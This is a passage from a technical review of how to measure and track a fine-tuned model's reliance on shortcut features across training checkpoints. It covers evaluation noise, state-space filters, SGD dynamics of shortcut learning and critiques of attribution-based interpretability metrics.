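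### Items and sampled outputs

Only new reviews can reduce the error for a frozen classifier. They are easy to get when the feature is a tag that software can add to any text, but not when the feature is rare. One pattern in UNMASK had only 27 usable pairs, and rerunning them would add no information.

The choice of reviews matters less for estimating changes in reliance than for estimating its level. If two checkpoints receive the same n reviews, the estimated change has variance 2V(1 − ρ)/n, where V is the variance of the tag's effect across reviews and ρ is the correlation between its effects at the two checkpoints. With V = 0.13, as in the matched-pair example, 50 reviews and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the change is 0.023. With fresh reviews at each checkpoint, it would be 0.072. If training changes which reviews the tag affects, ρ falls and less of the item error cancels.

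A language model that writes its answers adds another error, since it usually picks words partly at random. With n items and k sampled answers to each, the variance of a score is:

V(items)/n + V(outputs)/(nk)

For a fixed number of answers, new items therefore estimate the level better than repeats. When estimating changes on a fixed probe set, the first term mostly cancels and repeats are nearly as good. Output noise can remain noticeable even after averaging many answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores for frozen checkpoints under three sampling seeds. Each score averaged 32 answers per problem, yet the standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 mathematics problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30.

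Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve on fixed questions doesn't show item noise, so it could be perfectly smooth even if the questions were a poor sample. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Item error was about a sixth of output error. The difference between the runs had a z-score of 1.7 with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging each task over five consecutive checkpoints, so a plain average was enough to make a doubtful difference clear. If the averaging removed only output noise, the ratio of item error to output error would predict a z-score of about 3.6.

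All items also share the same prompt wording. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared evaluation set-ups on 26 small language models and found that using several prompts per task was consistently useful. The result of a reliance test with a single prompt could likewise reflect a quirk of that prompt rather than a property of the model.

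### Fluctuation from checkpoint to checkpoint

Some of the variation between checkpoints comes from real changes in the model. The latest batches of training data shift the weights, so a checkpoint may rely on a feature more than the checkpoints just before and after it. More testing measures this fluctuation more precisely but can't remove it.

The closest evidence on reliance comes from Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They fine-tuned BERT ten times on the sentence-pair task and tested it on HANS, the word-overlap test that McCoy and colleagues used. They split the variance of accuracy across the runs into two parts, where Cᵢ is 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 otherwise:

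Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over pairs i < j

If the examples had varied independently, the standard deviation on HANS would have been 0.10 points. It was 1.51, because the model tended to change its answers to many similar examples together. On a test of numerical reasoning, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 3.76. Adding more examples of the same kind reduces the independent variation but not the variation they share.

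Zhou and colleagues calculated these figures across runs, but they also found that within a run, accuracy on the numerical test could change dramatically between adjacent checkpoints while ordinary validation accuracy followed a smooth curve. They recommend more varied test examples, which would reduce the covariance. But some of that covariance is what a tracker is meant to measure, since a change in reliance on word overlap should affect many examples at once.

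*Signal and Noise* measured how much scores on ordinary benchmarks fluctuate during pretraining. For models with a billion parameters, accuracy on a set of science questions ranged over 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints. The researchers also trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated more at the end of a run also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82), between data orders (0.86) and from checkpoint to checkpoint over the whole run (0.95). One run can therefore show which benchmarks are likely to vary between runs, without the compute needed to train many models. The correlations don't imply that these kinds of noise are equally large.

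For some benchmarks, adding questions beyond the first thousand or so did little to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. Scores on a 300-question subset of one benchmark fluctuated less than scores on an automatically generated benchmark with about 30,000 questions.

These results concern benchmark scores, and reliance might behave differently. Reliance is the difference between the scores of tagged and untagged reviews, so a fluctuation that raises both equally cancels out, but a fluctuation in how much the model uses the tag remains. Nobody appears to have measured how large the remaining fluctuations are during fine-tuning.

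Differences between runs add to the uncertainty about a training recipe, but not about the run a developer is monitoring. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the random seed between fine-tuning runs produced variation roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points on 1,000 test items. To claim that one dataset produces more reliance on the tag than another, a developer needs several runs on each, however precisely they test the checkpoints.

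### A trend plus a transient

A state-space model can represent fluctuation separately from measurement error. Let ℓₜ be the trend in reliance and fₜ the temporary departure from it at checkpoint t:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + wₜ  (variance Q)

bₜ = ℓₜ + fₜ  (fₜ has variance F)

yₜ = bₜ + vₜ  (variance R)

The checkpoint's actual reliance is still bₜ, and a sufficiently large test will find it. Drift is a sustained change in ℓₜ. If the departures are independent, one innovation updates both quantities, with different gains:

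Gain for the trend = P/(P + F + R)

Gain for the checkpoint's own reliance = (P + F)/(P + F + R)

Suppose the trend typically moves by 0.02 per checkpoint, fluctuations around it have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the test has an error of 0.01. In the long run, the gain is 0.46 for the trend and 0.95 for the checkpoint's own value. A measurement 0.10 above the prediction therefore raises the trend estimate by 0.046 and the checkpoint estimate by 0.095. The errors in these two estimates are 0.022 and 0.010, respectively.

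A filter that leaves out the transient gives a poor estimate of either the trend or the checkpoint's reliance, depending on how R is set. If R is the test's sampling variance, the filter treats nearly every fluctuation as drift, and its calculated error for the trend would be 0.009 when the real error was 0.027. Adding F to R treats fluctuation as measurement error. This gives the right estimate of the trend, but as an estimate of the checkpoint's reliance, the trend has an error of 0.023, more than twice that of the raw measurement. The raw measurement is therefore better for deciding whether to release this checkpoint, and the trend is better for deciding whether training is heading towards the shortcut.

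The best reason to filter when every checkpoint can be tested again is that more testing can't remove the model's own fluctuations around the trend. In this example, even a perfect test of the newest checkpoint would miss the trend by 0.030, and filtering perfect tests would reduce that error to 0.021. But an equal average of recent checkpoints does nearly as well as a filter. With the 5,000-input test, averaging the last three checkpoints gives an error of 0.024, compared with the filter's 0.022. In the earlier case with 50 inputs and no transient, the best equal average covers nine checkpoints and has an error of 0.046, compared with the filter's 0.043. Choosing how many checkpoints to average still requires some idea of how noisy the measurements are.

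Averaging can also happen before the test. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe a checkpoint's weights as a central trend plus zero-mean random noise. They average the weights of recent checkpoints and evaluate the resulting model, while training continues from the latest checkpoint. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, averaging N of them divides its variance by N.

One study measured how consistently scores rose during pretraining, using a rank correlation averaged over four benchmarks. For a model with eight billion parameters, merging five checkpoints raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.73. Sampling 16 answers and scoring whether any was right raised it to 0.72, and combining the two methods raised it to 0.81. For a smaller model, the 16-answer scoring alone lowered the correlation from 0.64 to 0.56, while merging alone raised it to 0.79. A merged model needs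 only one test, but its reliance on a tag may not equal the average reliance of its source checkpoints. Merging five checkpoints also introduces a lag of two checkpoints when the trend is steady.

### Learning the sizes of the noises

Repeated testing also helps a filter, because it supplies R, the variance of the measurement error. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016) simulated series of 100 measurements from a simple state-space model and estimated the hidden values. In 29.6% of simulations, the error in those estimates was at least 50% larger than it would have been with the true parameters. Supplying the true measurement error reduced that share to 5.0%. Most failures occurred when measurement error was much larger than real change, which is also when a filter can help most.

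Their model included an extra parameter for how strongly each value depends on the last, and the problems were milder without it. However, a fine-tuning run may have only 20 checkpoints. Even when R is known, the developer also has to separate Q from F. Both are real changes in the model, so more test inputs can't distinguish them. Saving extra checkpoints during a flat part of the run would help, if they were far enough apart for the fluctuations to be independent.

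*Signal and Noise* gives some guidance on how many checkpoints to save. For 34 of 39 benchmarks and benchmark averages, 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate the size of the fluctuation to within 20% at least 95% of the time. That result is optimistic because the 20 came from the same 30 checkpoints that supplied the reference value. If the fluctuations were independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints would be that accurate closer to 80% of the time.

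### Getting more from each test

Improving the measurement may be easier than adding a filter, for example by recording probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers. On a set of programming problems, *Signal and Noise* replaced the share of correct programs with a score based on the probability of the reference answer, and the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. The equivalent for reliance is to measure how much the tag changes the probability of "positive", which can show a change in reliance before any answer flips.

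Another option is to choose the items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from educational testing that gives stronger students harder questions. They used the results of 102 other language models to estimate each question's difficulty d and its discrimination a, which describes how sharply success depends on ability. A model with ability θ then answers correctly with probability p, and the question provides information I about θ:

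p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))  I = a²p(1 − p)

A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right, so the best set of questions changes during training. The method repeatedly picks the most informative remaining question and updates the estimate of θ.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the adaptive method on checkpoints from six pretraining runs. They measured noise as the total distance a curve moved up and down, divided by its net change, so a steadily rising curve would score about 1. With 50 questions, accuracy on a random set scored 19.1 and the adaptive method scored 6.5. With 500 questions, the scores were 10.2 and 4.9. Estimating ability from random questions scored 15.7 with 50 questions and 10.9 with 500, so most of the improvement came from choosing the questions. In one run, the number of questions needed for a fixed precision varied from about 20 to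 more than 80.

Those scores measure ability, and the method doesn't transfer directly to reliance. Suppose a fifth of reviews are lukewarm, and the tag moves the model's probability by 0.30 on those and by 0.02 on the rest. Average reliance is 0.076, but a test that chose only the most responsive reviews would give 0.30. A developer can still draw half of the test inputs from the lukewarm group, as long as that group keeps a weight of one fifth in the average. The mix of inputs should also stay fixed across checkpoints, or changes in the inputs will look like changes in the model.

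### When is a filter worth using?

For a review classifier with a tag that software can add or remove, the sensible choice is to test each checkpoint on thousands of matched pairs and plot the results. If they fluctuate, a moving average over a few checkpoints will show the trend nearly as well as a filter.

Tests of AI agents, which work through many steps to complete a task, are much more expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. The most expensive model listed in *EarlyEval* (2026) costs more than $2,200 for one pass through a single benchmark of software tasks with images. A reliance test needs at least two passes per checkpoint, one with the feature and one without.

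*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports a cost of about $225 for all of SWE-bench Verified and $41 to $80 for a fifth of its tasks. Testing 20 checkpoints in both arms would therefore cost $9,000 with all 500 tasks, or between $1,640 and $3,200 with 100. By the unpaired formula, the error is 0.032 with 500 tasks per arm and 0.071 with 100. A filter would reduce the 100-task error to 0.035 if the trend moved by 0.02 per checkpoint and there were no transients. This would recover most of the lost precision for about a third of the price or less, but with a lag of three checkpoints. The 100 tasks would have to be representative, not chosen to find failures. The same reasoning applies when people have to judge the model's answers, or when a rare feature provides only a few dozen pairs.

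A filter can also be worthwhile when there are many suspected features. Testing 100 features on 5,000 matched pairs each takes a million forward passes per checkpoint. A developer could instead test ten features at a time, in rotation, and use the filter to carry forward the estimates for the rest. With changes of 0.02 per checkpoint, the error for a feature would grow from about 0.005 just after its test to 0.063 just before the next one. An error of that size is small enough for the developer to notice a large shift towards a shortcut, and they could then test that feature at every checkpoint.

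## How does training itself move a model's reliance?

Most of the filters so far have used a random walk, which has no preferred direction. An optimiser changes the weights in the direction that reduces the training loss, so the training data and the current weights partly determine how reliance changes next. For linear regression, the transition equation follows directly from the update rule.

### Gradient descent as a transition equation

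Suppose a model predicts the label y as x·b, where x lists the features, each with mean zero, and b lists their coefficients. Raising feature j by one unit changes the output by bⱼ, so the coefficients are the model's reliance on the features. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, draws a small batch of examples at each step and moves b in the direction that reduces the squared error on that batch. With step size h (the learning rate), the update is:

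bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + h(E[xy] − Sbₜ) + noise

From here on, S is the covariance matrix of the features, not the innovation variance. The noise comes from the difference between this batch and the average batch. The best-fitting coefficients b\* satisfy Sb\* = E[xy], and substituting this into the update gives:

bₜ₊₁ = b\* + (I − hS)(bₜ − b\*) + noise

This is a linear state-space transition, so a Kalman filter can use it directly. If h is small enough for training to be stable, each step removes part of the remaining distance to b\*, so the process is mean-reverting, unlike a random walk.

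The noise keeps the coefficients from settling exactly at b\*. If the labels contain independent errors with variance σ² and each batch has B examples, the coefficients end up fluctuating around b\* with a variance of about hσ²/(2B) in every direction. Unlike the variance of a random walk, this variance does not keep growing.

Physicists call the continuous-time version the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) derives it for linear regression with momentum and weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The derivation assumes that the noise covariance doesn't depend on the current weights and varies along the same directions as S. Independent label errors satisfy both conditions near b\*. Far from b\*, the model's own errors add to the noise, so the noise is larger early in training.

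For other models, the equation is an approximation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) derives it by assuming that the gradient noise is normally distributed and that the run has settled near a local minimum, where the loss is roughly quadratic. These assumptions are more realistic late in a run than early on.

### A shortcut that rises and then fades

In an example with two features, the label equals the core feature, which has variance 1. The shortcut has variance 4 and a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature, so their covariance is 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8. The target b\* is 1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut, and both coefficients start at 0. Without noise and with small steps, the update becomes db/dt = S(b\* − b), where t is the number of steps multiplied by h.

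At the start, the core coefficient rises at a rate of 1 and the shortcut coefficient at a rate of 1.8, even though the shortcut's final value is zero. The gradient depends on how strongly each feature varies with the label, and the shortcut's larger variance gives it the larger covariance. The eigenvalues of S, 4.84 and 0.157, are the rates at which errors shrink along two combinations of the features. The solution is:

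core(t) = 1 − 0.180e^(−4.84t) − 0.820e^(−0.157t)

shortcut(t) = 0.384(e^(−0.157t) − e^(−4.84t))

The shortcut coefficient peaks at t = ln(4.84/0.157)/(4.84 − 0.157) = 0.73. The table also gives the mean squared error on data like the training data and on data where the shortcut has the same variance but is uncorrelated with the label.

| Time | Core coefficient | Shortcut coefficient | Error, correlation intact | Error, correlation broken |
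|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the fast phase, the model learns a mixture of the two features that predicts most of the label. In the slow phase, it shifts weight from the shortcut to the core feature. By time 0.73, the ordinary error has fallen by 90%, but when the correlation is broken, the model does hardly better than one that always predicts zero. Shifting the shortcut by one standard deviation then changes the output by 0.66, compared with 0.26 for the core feature.

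Early drift towards a shortcut can therefore be temporary if training continues. With h fixed at 0.01, the peak comes at step 73, and training reaches time 10 at step 1,000. If h starts at 0.01 but shrinks by 1% per step, the total time never exceeds 1. The core feature's coefficient then ends at about 0.30 and the shortcut's at about 0.33, however many steps the run takes.

Weight decay can also make some of the model's reliance on the shortcut permanent. It moves the target from b\* to the ridge regression solution, (S + aI)⁻¹Sb\*, where a is the strength of the penalty. A fairly strong penalty of a = 0.1 gives final coefficients of 0.68 for the core feature and 0.14 for the shortcut.

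Fine-tuning can start with nonzero coefficients. If pretraining had already given the core feature a coefficient of 0.5, the shortcut's coefficient would peak at the same time but at half the height, 0.17. A pretrained model that already solves most of the task leaves less error for the shortcut to explain.

### Why classifiers can behave differently

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which weights each example by the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Examples the model already classifies correctly and confidently have little effect on the next update. The transition is therefore no longer linear, and a shortcut coefficient need not return to zero.

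Suppose both features take the values +1 and −1, the label equals the core feature, and the shortcut agrees with it in 90% of examples. A linear classifier's logit is c times the core feature plus s times the shortcut. Under gradient descent, the shortcut coefficient changes at the rate:

ds/dt = 0.9/(1 + e^(c+s)) − 0.1/(1 + e^(c−s))

The first term comes from the examples where the features agree and the second from those where they disagree. Once c is large, the two terms balance when e^(2s) = 9, or s = 1.10. Starting from zero, s rises to about 1.14 and then falls back to 1.10, while c keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of time. The same data would bring s back to zero under squared loss.

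As with the two review classifiers, the result depends on the scale. Switching the shortcut from −1 to +1 continues to shift the output's log-odds by 2.2, but its effect on the probability peaks at 0.28 around time 5 and falls to 0.05 by time 100.

In these linear models, the core feature is a single input that the model can use from the first step. A neural network may have to construct that feature from several inputs, which gives it more time to learn an easy shortcut first.

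### Easy features in neural networks

Murali and colleagues showed in their stacked-image experiments that spurious features do harm only when they are easier than the core feature. They believed they were the first to use training dynamics to detect spurious learning. They measured ease by prediction depth. At each layer, a simple classifier labels an image by comparing its activations with those of training images. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the label no longer changes. Digits had an average depth of 2.2, pictures of clothing 3.9, and photographs of aeroplanes and cars 6.8.

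In all the experiments, plots of prediction depth revealed the shortcut within two epochs, or passes through the training data. An early peak in such a plot is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. Models trained with the same recipe could also differ widely in which features they relied on. In one dataset, where the shortcut was a small white patch and the core feature was a digit, core-only accuracy over four runs was 69% ± 20 points, while validation accuracy was almost exactly 100%.

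Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied the difficulty of the shortcut. They used parity functions, which multiply several inputs of +1 or −1 and become harder to learn as the number of inputs grows. They trained a small network on a constant supply of new data, so it couldn't memorise examples. A shortcut easier than the core feature delayed learning of that feature, even when the two were almost equally difficult. The strength of the correlation between shortcut and label mattered little up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. Yet the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of examples.

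The network also kept the shortcut after learning the core feature. Retraining the final layer could still recover the shortcut, and the original final-layer weights on it stayed stable, especially when the correlation was strong. With functions that a network learns in stages, progress on the shortcut and the core feature happened together, so a tracker should allow the two learning phases to overlap.

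### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this delay. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, so it is positive when they differ and negative when they match. Neither coordinate predicts the label alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which disagrees with the label in a share p of examples, and the remaining coordinates are random. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer network together, using fresh batches and the logistic loss.

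The theorem applies when p shrinks faster than 1/log d, so the correlation becomes nearly perfect as the inputs grow longer. With very small initial weights, it covers a run of order log(d)/h steps, about as many as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. At that point, for a large constant C and with probability at least 1 − d^(−C):

accuracy where the shortcut agrees with the label ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

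accuracy where it disagrees ≤ d^(−C)

The network is therefore right almost whenever the shortcut is right and wrong almost whenever it is wrong. The proof follows the weights through three phases:

| Phase | Order of steps | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | √(log d / d)/h | Each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Rapid growth | log(log d)/h | The shortcut weights grow exponentially until they determine nearly every answer |
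| Suppression | log(d)/h, with very small initial weights | The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow |

During rapid growth, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR signal increase at similar proportional rates. But each update also includes a constant term that is about √d times smaller for the signal, so the shortcut's weight gets far ahead.

The shortcut suppresses the signal because the logistic loss gives little weight to examples the network already classifies correctly by a large margin. Let γ be the typical margin where the shortcut agrees with the label, measured as the size of the logit in favour of the correct answer. As γ grows, the part of the signal's growth that is proportional to its current size shrinks by a factor of about e^(−γ). The shortcut has already removed most of the errors from which the network would have learned the XOR rule, and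 the remaining errors are too rare to compensate.

If p stays constant instead, those rare errors eventually matter. In the suppression phase, each shortcut weight w changes by about:

hw(1 − p − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)))

The shortcut weights stop growing when γ = ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 for p = 0.1. If γ overshoots this value, they begin to shrink and suppress the signal less. In simulations with 100 coordinates, several units picked up the XOR signal around step 500 when p was large enough. The shortcut weights rose and then fell, but not to zero, and separate groups of units carried the two features.

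LaBonte and Muthukumar also reduced the problem to a single unit and calculated how long the signal takes to overtake the shortcut once the shortcut has reached its equilibrium. With γ\* = ln((1 − p)/p) and initial signal weight u, the crossing time is:

ln(√γ\*/u) / [2p(1 − p)γ\*]

With u = 0.01, this gives a transition time of 12.6 for p = 0.1 and 59 for p = 0.01, again measured in steps times h. Removing nine-tenths of the counterexamples therefore makes the transition take almost five times as long.

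The full theorem covers only near-perfect correlations and networks that start from small random weights, while the constant-p results are based on simulations and the one-unit model. A fine-tuned network may already encode the core feature, which would shorten the delay. It can also lose that feature. In fine-tuned image models, Tsoy and Konstantinov traced the loss of core features mainly to the deeper layers and the encoding of spurious ones mainly to the shallower layers. The theorem explains how a shortcut can block a core feature, but it can't predict the timing in a particular fine-tuning run.

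### Noise in the data and in the optimiser

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observed a similar sequence on Colored-MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour agreed with the label in 90% of images. The network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Colour accounted for 25% of the pixel variance and the digit group for 17%, which fits the linear example, where the model initially learns the feature with more variance faster.

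Random noise in the images kept colour dominant, while smaller training batches reduced the bias towards it. Li and colleagues explain this with a model from evolutionary game theory. Each training example is a player that can adopt a core strategy or a shortcut strategy, depending on which part of the network its gradient mainly trains. A player's payoff is the reduction in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. Under their assumptions, training on the full dataset at every step leads all examples to the shortcut strategy, while random batches lead them all to the core strategy.

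Those assumptions are strong. They require the network to already contain separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut, each example to have exactly one of each feature, and the loss to be squared error. A test on a trained network gave the first assumption some support. When the researchers retrained its final layer to use as few units as possible, three of the 32 units carried the digit and one carried the colour.

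The experimental comparison is weaker evidence for the role of optimiser noise. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies of 97.1% and 98.1% respectively. The test data kept the colour correlation, so these test accuracies don't measure reliance on colour. The per-example gradients separated by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training. But small batches give many more updates per epoch, so unless the two runs had the same number of updates, the small-batch run may have got further into the slow phase.

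The continuous version of their model slows the learning of both subnetworks over time by multiplying it by e^(−τt), where a larger τ represents noisier data. When the shortcut subnetwork started ahead, the core subnetwork overtook it at τ = 0.3 but not at τ = 0.8. In both this model and the linear example with a shrinking step size, a lead that would have been temporary becomes permanent if learning stops too soon.

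### Recovery after suppression

The slow phase can also move a model towards a spurious feature. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues consider a two-layer linear network that already uses a spurious feature because the training data reward it. They remove the feature's direction from the hidden layer and continue training. The original direction receives no further gradient, but the network immediately begins to rebuild the feature along the direction it uses to read the core features.

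Suppose the spurious feature and a combination of core features each have variance 1 and have correlation ρ. With the learning speeds held constant, the share of the original spurious coefficient that has returned by time t is:

1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t))

Here μ sets the overall speed. In the fast phase, about half of the coefficient returns, while the core features temporarily compensate for the missing half. In the slow phase, that extra weight moves back to the spurious feature.

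At ρ = 0.95, the core features' extra weight peaks when 53% of the spurious coefficient has returned. By then, only 2.1% of the loss caused by the removal remains. Recovering 90% of the coefficient takes about 17 times as long. Stopping after the fast phase therefore keeps nearly all the performance with about half the reliance on the spurious feature. This doesn't work if the features are uncorrelated, because the core features can't compensate.

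In the two-feature example, stopping early left the model with a shortcut that further training would have removed, because the best-fitting coefficient of the spurious feature was zero. Here that coefficient is nonzero, so stopping early avoids a spurious feature that further training would restore. The closed formula holds only for squared loss, but simulations with the logistic loss showed the same two phases.

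### A better transition for the filter

With linear features and a known target, a filter can replace its random-walk prediction with:

predicted b = b\* + A(m − b\*)  P = ACAᵀ + Q

Here m and C are the previous estimate and its covariance, and A = e^(−Sτ), where τ is the number of steps between checkpoints multiplied by h. The off-diagonal entries of A let the filter predict a rise in the shortcut coefficient from an error in the core coefficient. A separate mean-reverting filter for the shortcut can't do this. In the example, it would predict no movement because its starting value and target are both zero.

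Suppose a developer knew the exact coefficients and their slopes at time 0.25 and wanted to predict the shortcut coefficient at time 2, when its true value is 0.28. A random walk predicts 0.25, which is close only because the coefficient's rise and fall nearly cancel. Extending the current slope gives 1.12. The coupled transition gives 0.28 because it generated the example.

A developer fine-tuning a network doesn't know A or b\*. The covariance that matters there is that of the network's internal features, which training can change. For two features, A and b\* already contain six numbers, too many to estimate reliably from one run of 20 checkpoints. Earlier runs with the same recipe could help. A simpler choice is the local linear trend model with a slope that fades:

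gₜ = φgₜ₋₁ + zₜ

With φ = 0.5, a current slope of 0.10 per checkpoint predicts a total further rise of 0.20. Including the slope reduces the random-walk filter's lag during a steady rise, and damping it keeps the predicted rise from continuing indefinitely.

Assuming the wrong target can hide a shortcut. If reliance stays at 0.30 but a filter with the earlier values Q = 0.01 and R = 0.04 assumes that it shrinks by 10% per checkpoint towards zero, the estimate settles at about 0.25 on average. More precise measurements would bring the estimate closer to 0.30. Zero is a poor default target for a suspected shortcut because it builds in the assumption that the shortcut will disappear.

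The derivation also supports measuring time by the sum of the learning rates. *Statistical inference using SGD* (2017) writes the approach to the target as:

dΔ = −HΔ dT + √h G^½ dB

Δ is the distance from the target, H the curvature of the loss (S in linear regression), G the covariance of the gradient noise, and B a continuous random walk. Each step advances T by about the learning rate h, so the systematic movement depends on Σh, while the variance of the random movement depends on Σh². Over 1,000 steps, cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces Σh from 10 to 1 and Σh² from 0.1 to 0.001. A filter that scales Q by Σh alone would therefore allow too much random change late in the run. Both sums are only rough guides for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update for each weight separately.

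Gradient noise also produces fluctuations that can last for several checkpoints. In the two-feature example, with checkpoints one unit of time apart, a fluctuation along the slow combination of features keeps 85% of its size from one checkpoint to the next, while one along the fast combination keeps less than 1%. Treating all fluctuations as independent across checkpoints would make an average of neighbouring checkpoints look more precise than it is.

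Checkpoints should be closest together where reliance is likely to change fastest. With h = 0.01, saving every 100 steps up to step 1,000 gives ten checkpoints, and the shortcut coefficient is falling at all but the first. Saving at steps 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,000 takes only eight checkpoints and captures both the rise and the fall. If the run begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, the developer should space the early checkpoints by Σh instead of by steps. Later changes, such as drift towards a reward-driven proxy, may need a second group of closely spaced checkpoints.

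## What have interpretability studies across checkpoints found?

Interpretability researchers study how a network arrives at its outputs, and some have applied their methods to series of checkpoints. The scores these methods produce are the main alternative to a filter that tracks matched-pair results. Most measure what a network encodes, or how much its activations have changed, rather than what it relies on.

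### The Reasoning Stabilization Point

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) presents the closest alternative to a reliance tracker. It computes attributions after every epoch of fine-tuning, measures how much they have changed since the previous epoch, and picks the epoch at which they settle.

For each probe input x, Dhayalkar scores the tokens (words or parts of words) with gradient × input, takes the absolute values and divides them by their sum. The result, aₜ(x), gives each token's share of the total attribution at epoch t. The average change between epochs is the explanation drift:

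Dₜ = average over x of [1 − ρ(aₜ(x), aₜ₋₁(x))]

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when both epochs put the tokens in the same order of importance. The stabilization point is the first epoch at which average drift over a short window is no higher than the median for the whole run. For a run of T epochs and the window of two that Dhayalkar used, it is the first t for which:

(Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁)/2 ≤ median(D₂, …, D_T)

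Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Each run lasted five epochs, and the study used three random seeds and a probe set of 500 validation examples. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run, which Dhayalkar takes as evidence that explanations settle early.

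The rule gives epoch 3 for any five-epoch run in which drift falls steadily. Such a run has four drift values, and their median is (D₃ + D₄)/2. The average for the window starting at epoch 2 is above this median, and the average for the window starting at epoch 3 equals it. Drift values of 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 therefore give epoch 3, but so do 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, even though the order of the tokens would still be changing drastically when training ended. With ten epochs, every steadily falling curve gives epoch 6. The result is evidence that drift fell, but not that the explanations were stable by epoch 3.

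The median also includes drift from the end of the run. A developer can't calculate the stabilization point until training is over, so they can't use the rule to decide when to stop.

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by adding one of two made-up tokens, chosen to match the label, to the start of 80% of the training examples. The validation examples contained neither token. Dhayalkar measured the planted token's average share of the attribution on 200 training examples that contained it. In the plotted runs, which used one seed per model and task, this share peaked near epoch 3. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions can expose growing reliance on a shortcut while validation accuracy remains competitive.

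But accuracy on the clean validation data did register the shortcut:

| Model and task | Peak accuracy, normal training | Peak accuracy, token planted |
|---|---:|---:|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| DistilBERT, question and answer | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| MiniLM, sentiment | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| MiniLM, question and answer | 91.4% | 88.8% |

It fell in all four cases, and the largest fall was about 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. A developer with only one run would have no normal run to compare it with, and validation data from the same source as the training data would also contain the planted token. Attributions might well help in that harder situation, but this experiment didn't test that.

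Explanation drift also didn't help expose the shortcut. Dhayalkar computed drift on validation examples, which never contained the planted token, so it couldn't show attribution moving to that token. The token's share of the attribution could show this shift, but only because Dhayalkar knew which token to look for. Anyone who knows the token can measure reliance on it directly with matched pairs.

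The formula for drift discards information needed to track reliance. Because it uses absolute values, a word that counts towards "positive" at one epoch and equally strongly against it at the next shows no change. Because it uses ranks, the FilmClub tag's share could grow from 30% to 90% without any drift, as long as the tag already ranked first and the other words kept their order. A model that relied on the tag consistently would also show low drift. These problems would remain even if gradient × input were faithful, which is doubtful.

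### Following internal features

Other studies follow internal features instead of words in the input. The hidden Markov models of training summarised a network's weights with a few statistics, but these studies break its activations or weights into thousands of parts. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

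f = ReLU(Ex + e)  x̂ = Vf + v

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one internal feature, and the matching column of V is its direction. Training adjusts the matrices E and V and the constants e and v so that x̂ is close to x while most entries of f are zero. The features don't have to be named in advance, so someone has to work out after training what each one responds to, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

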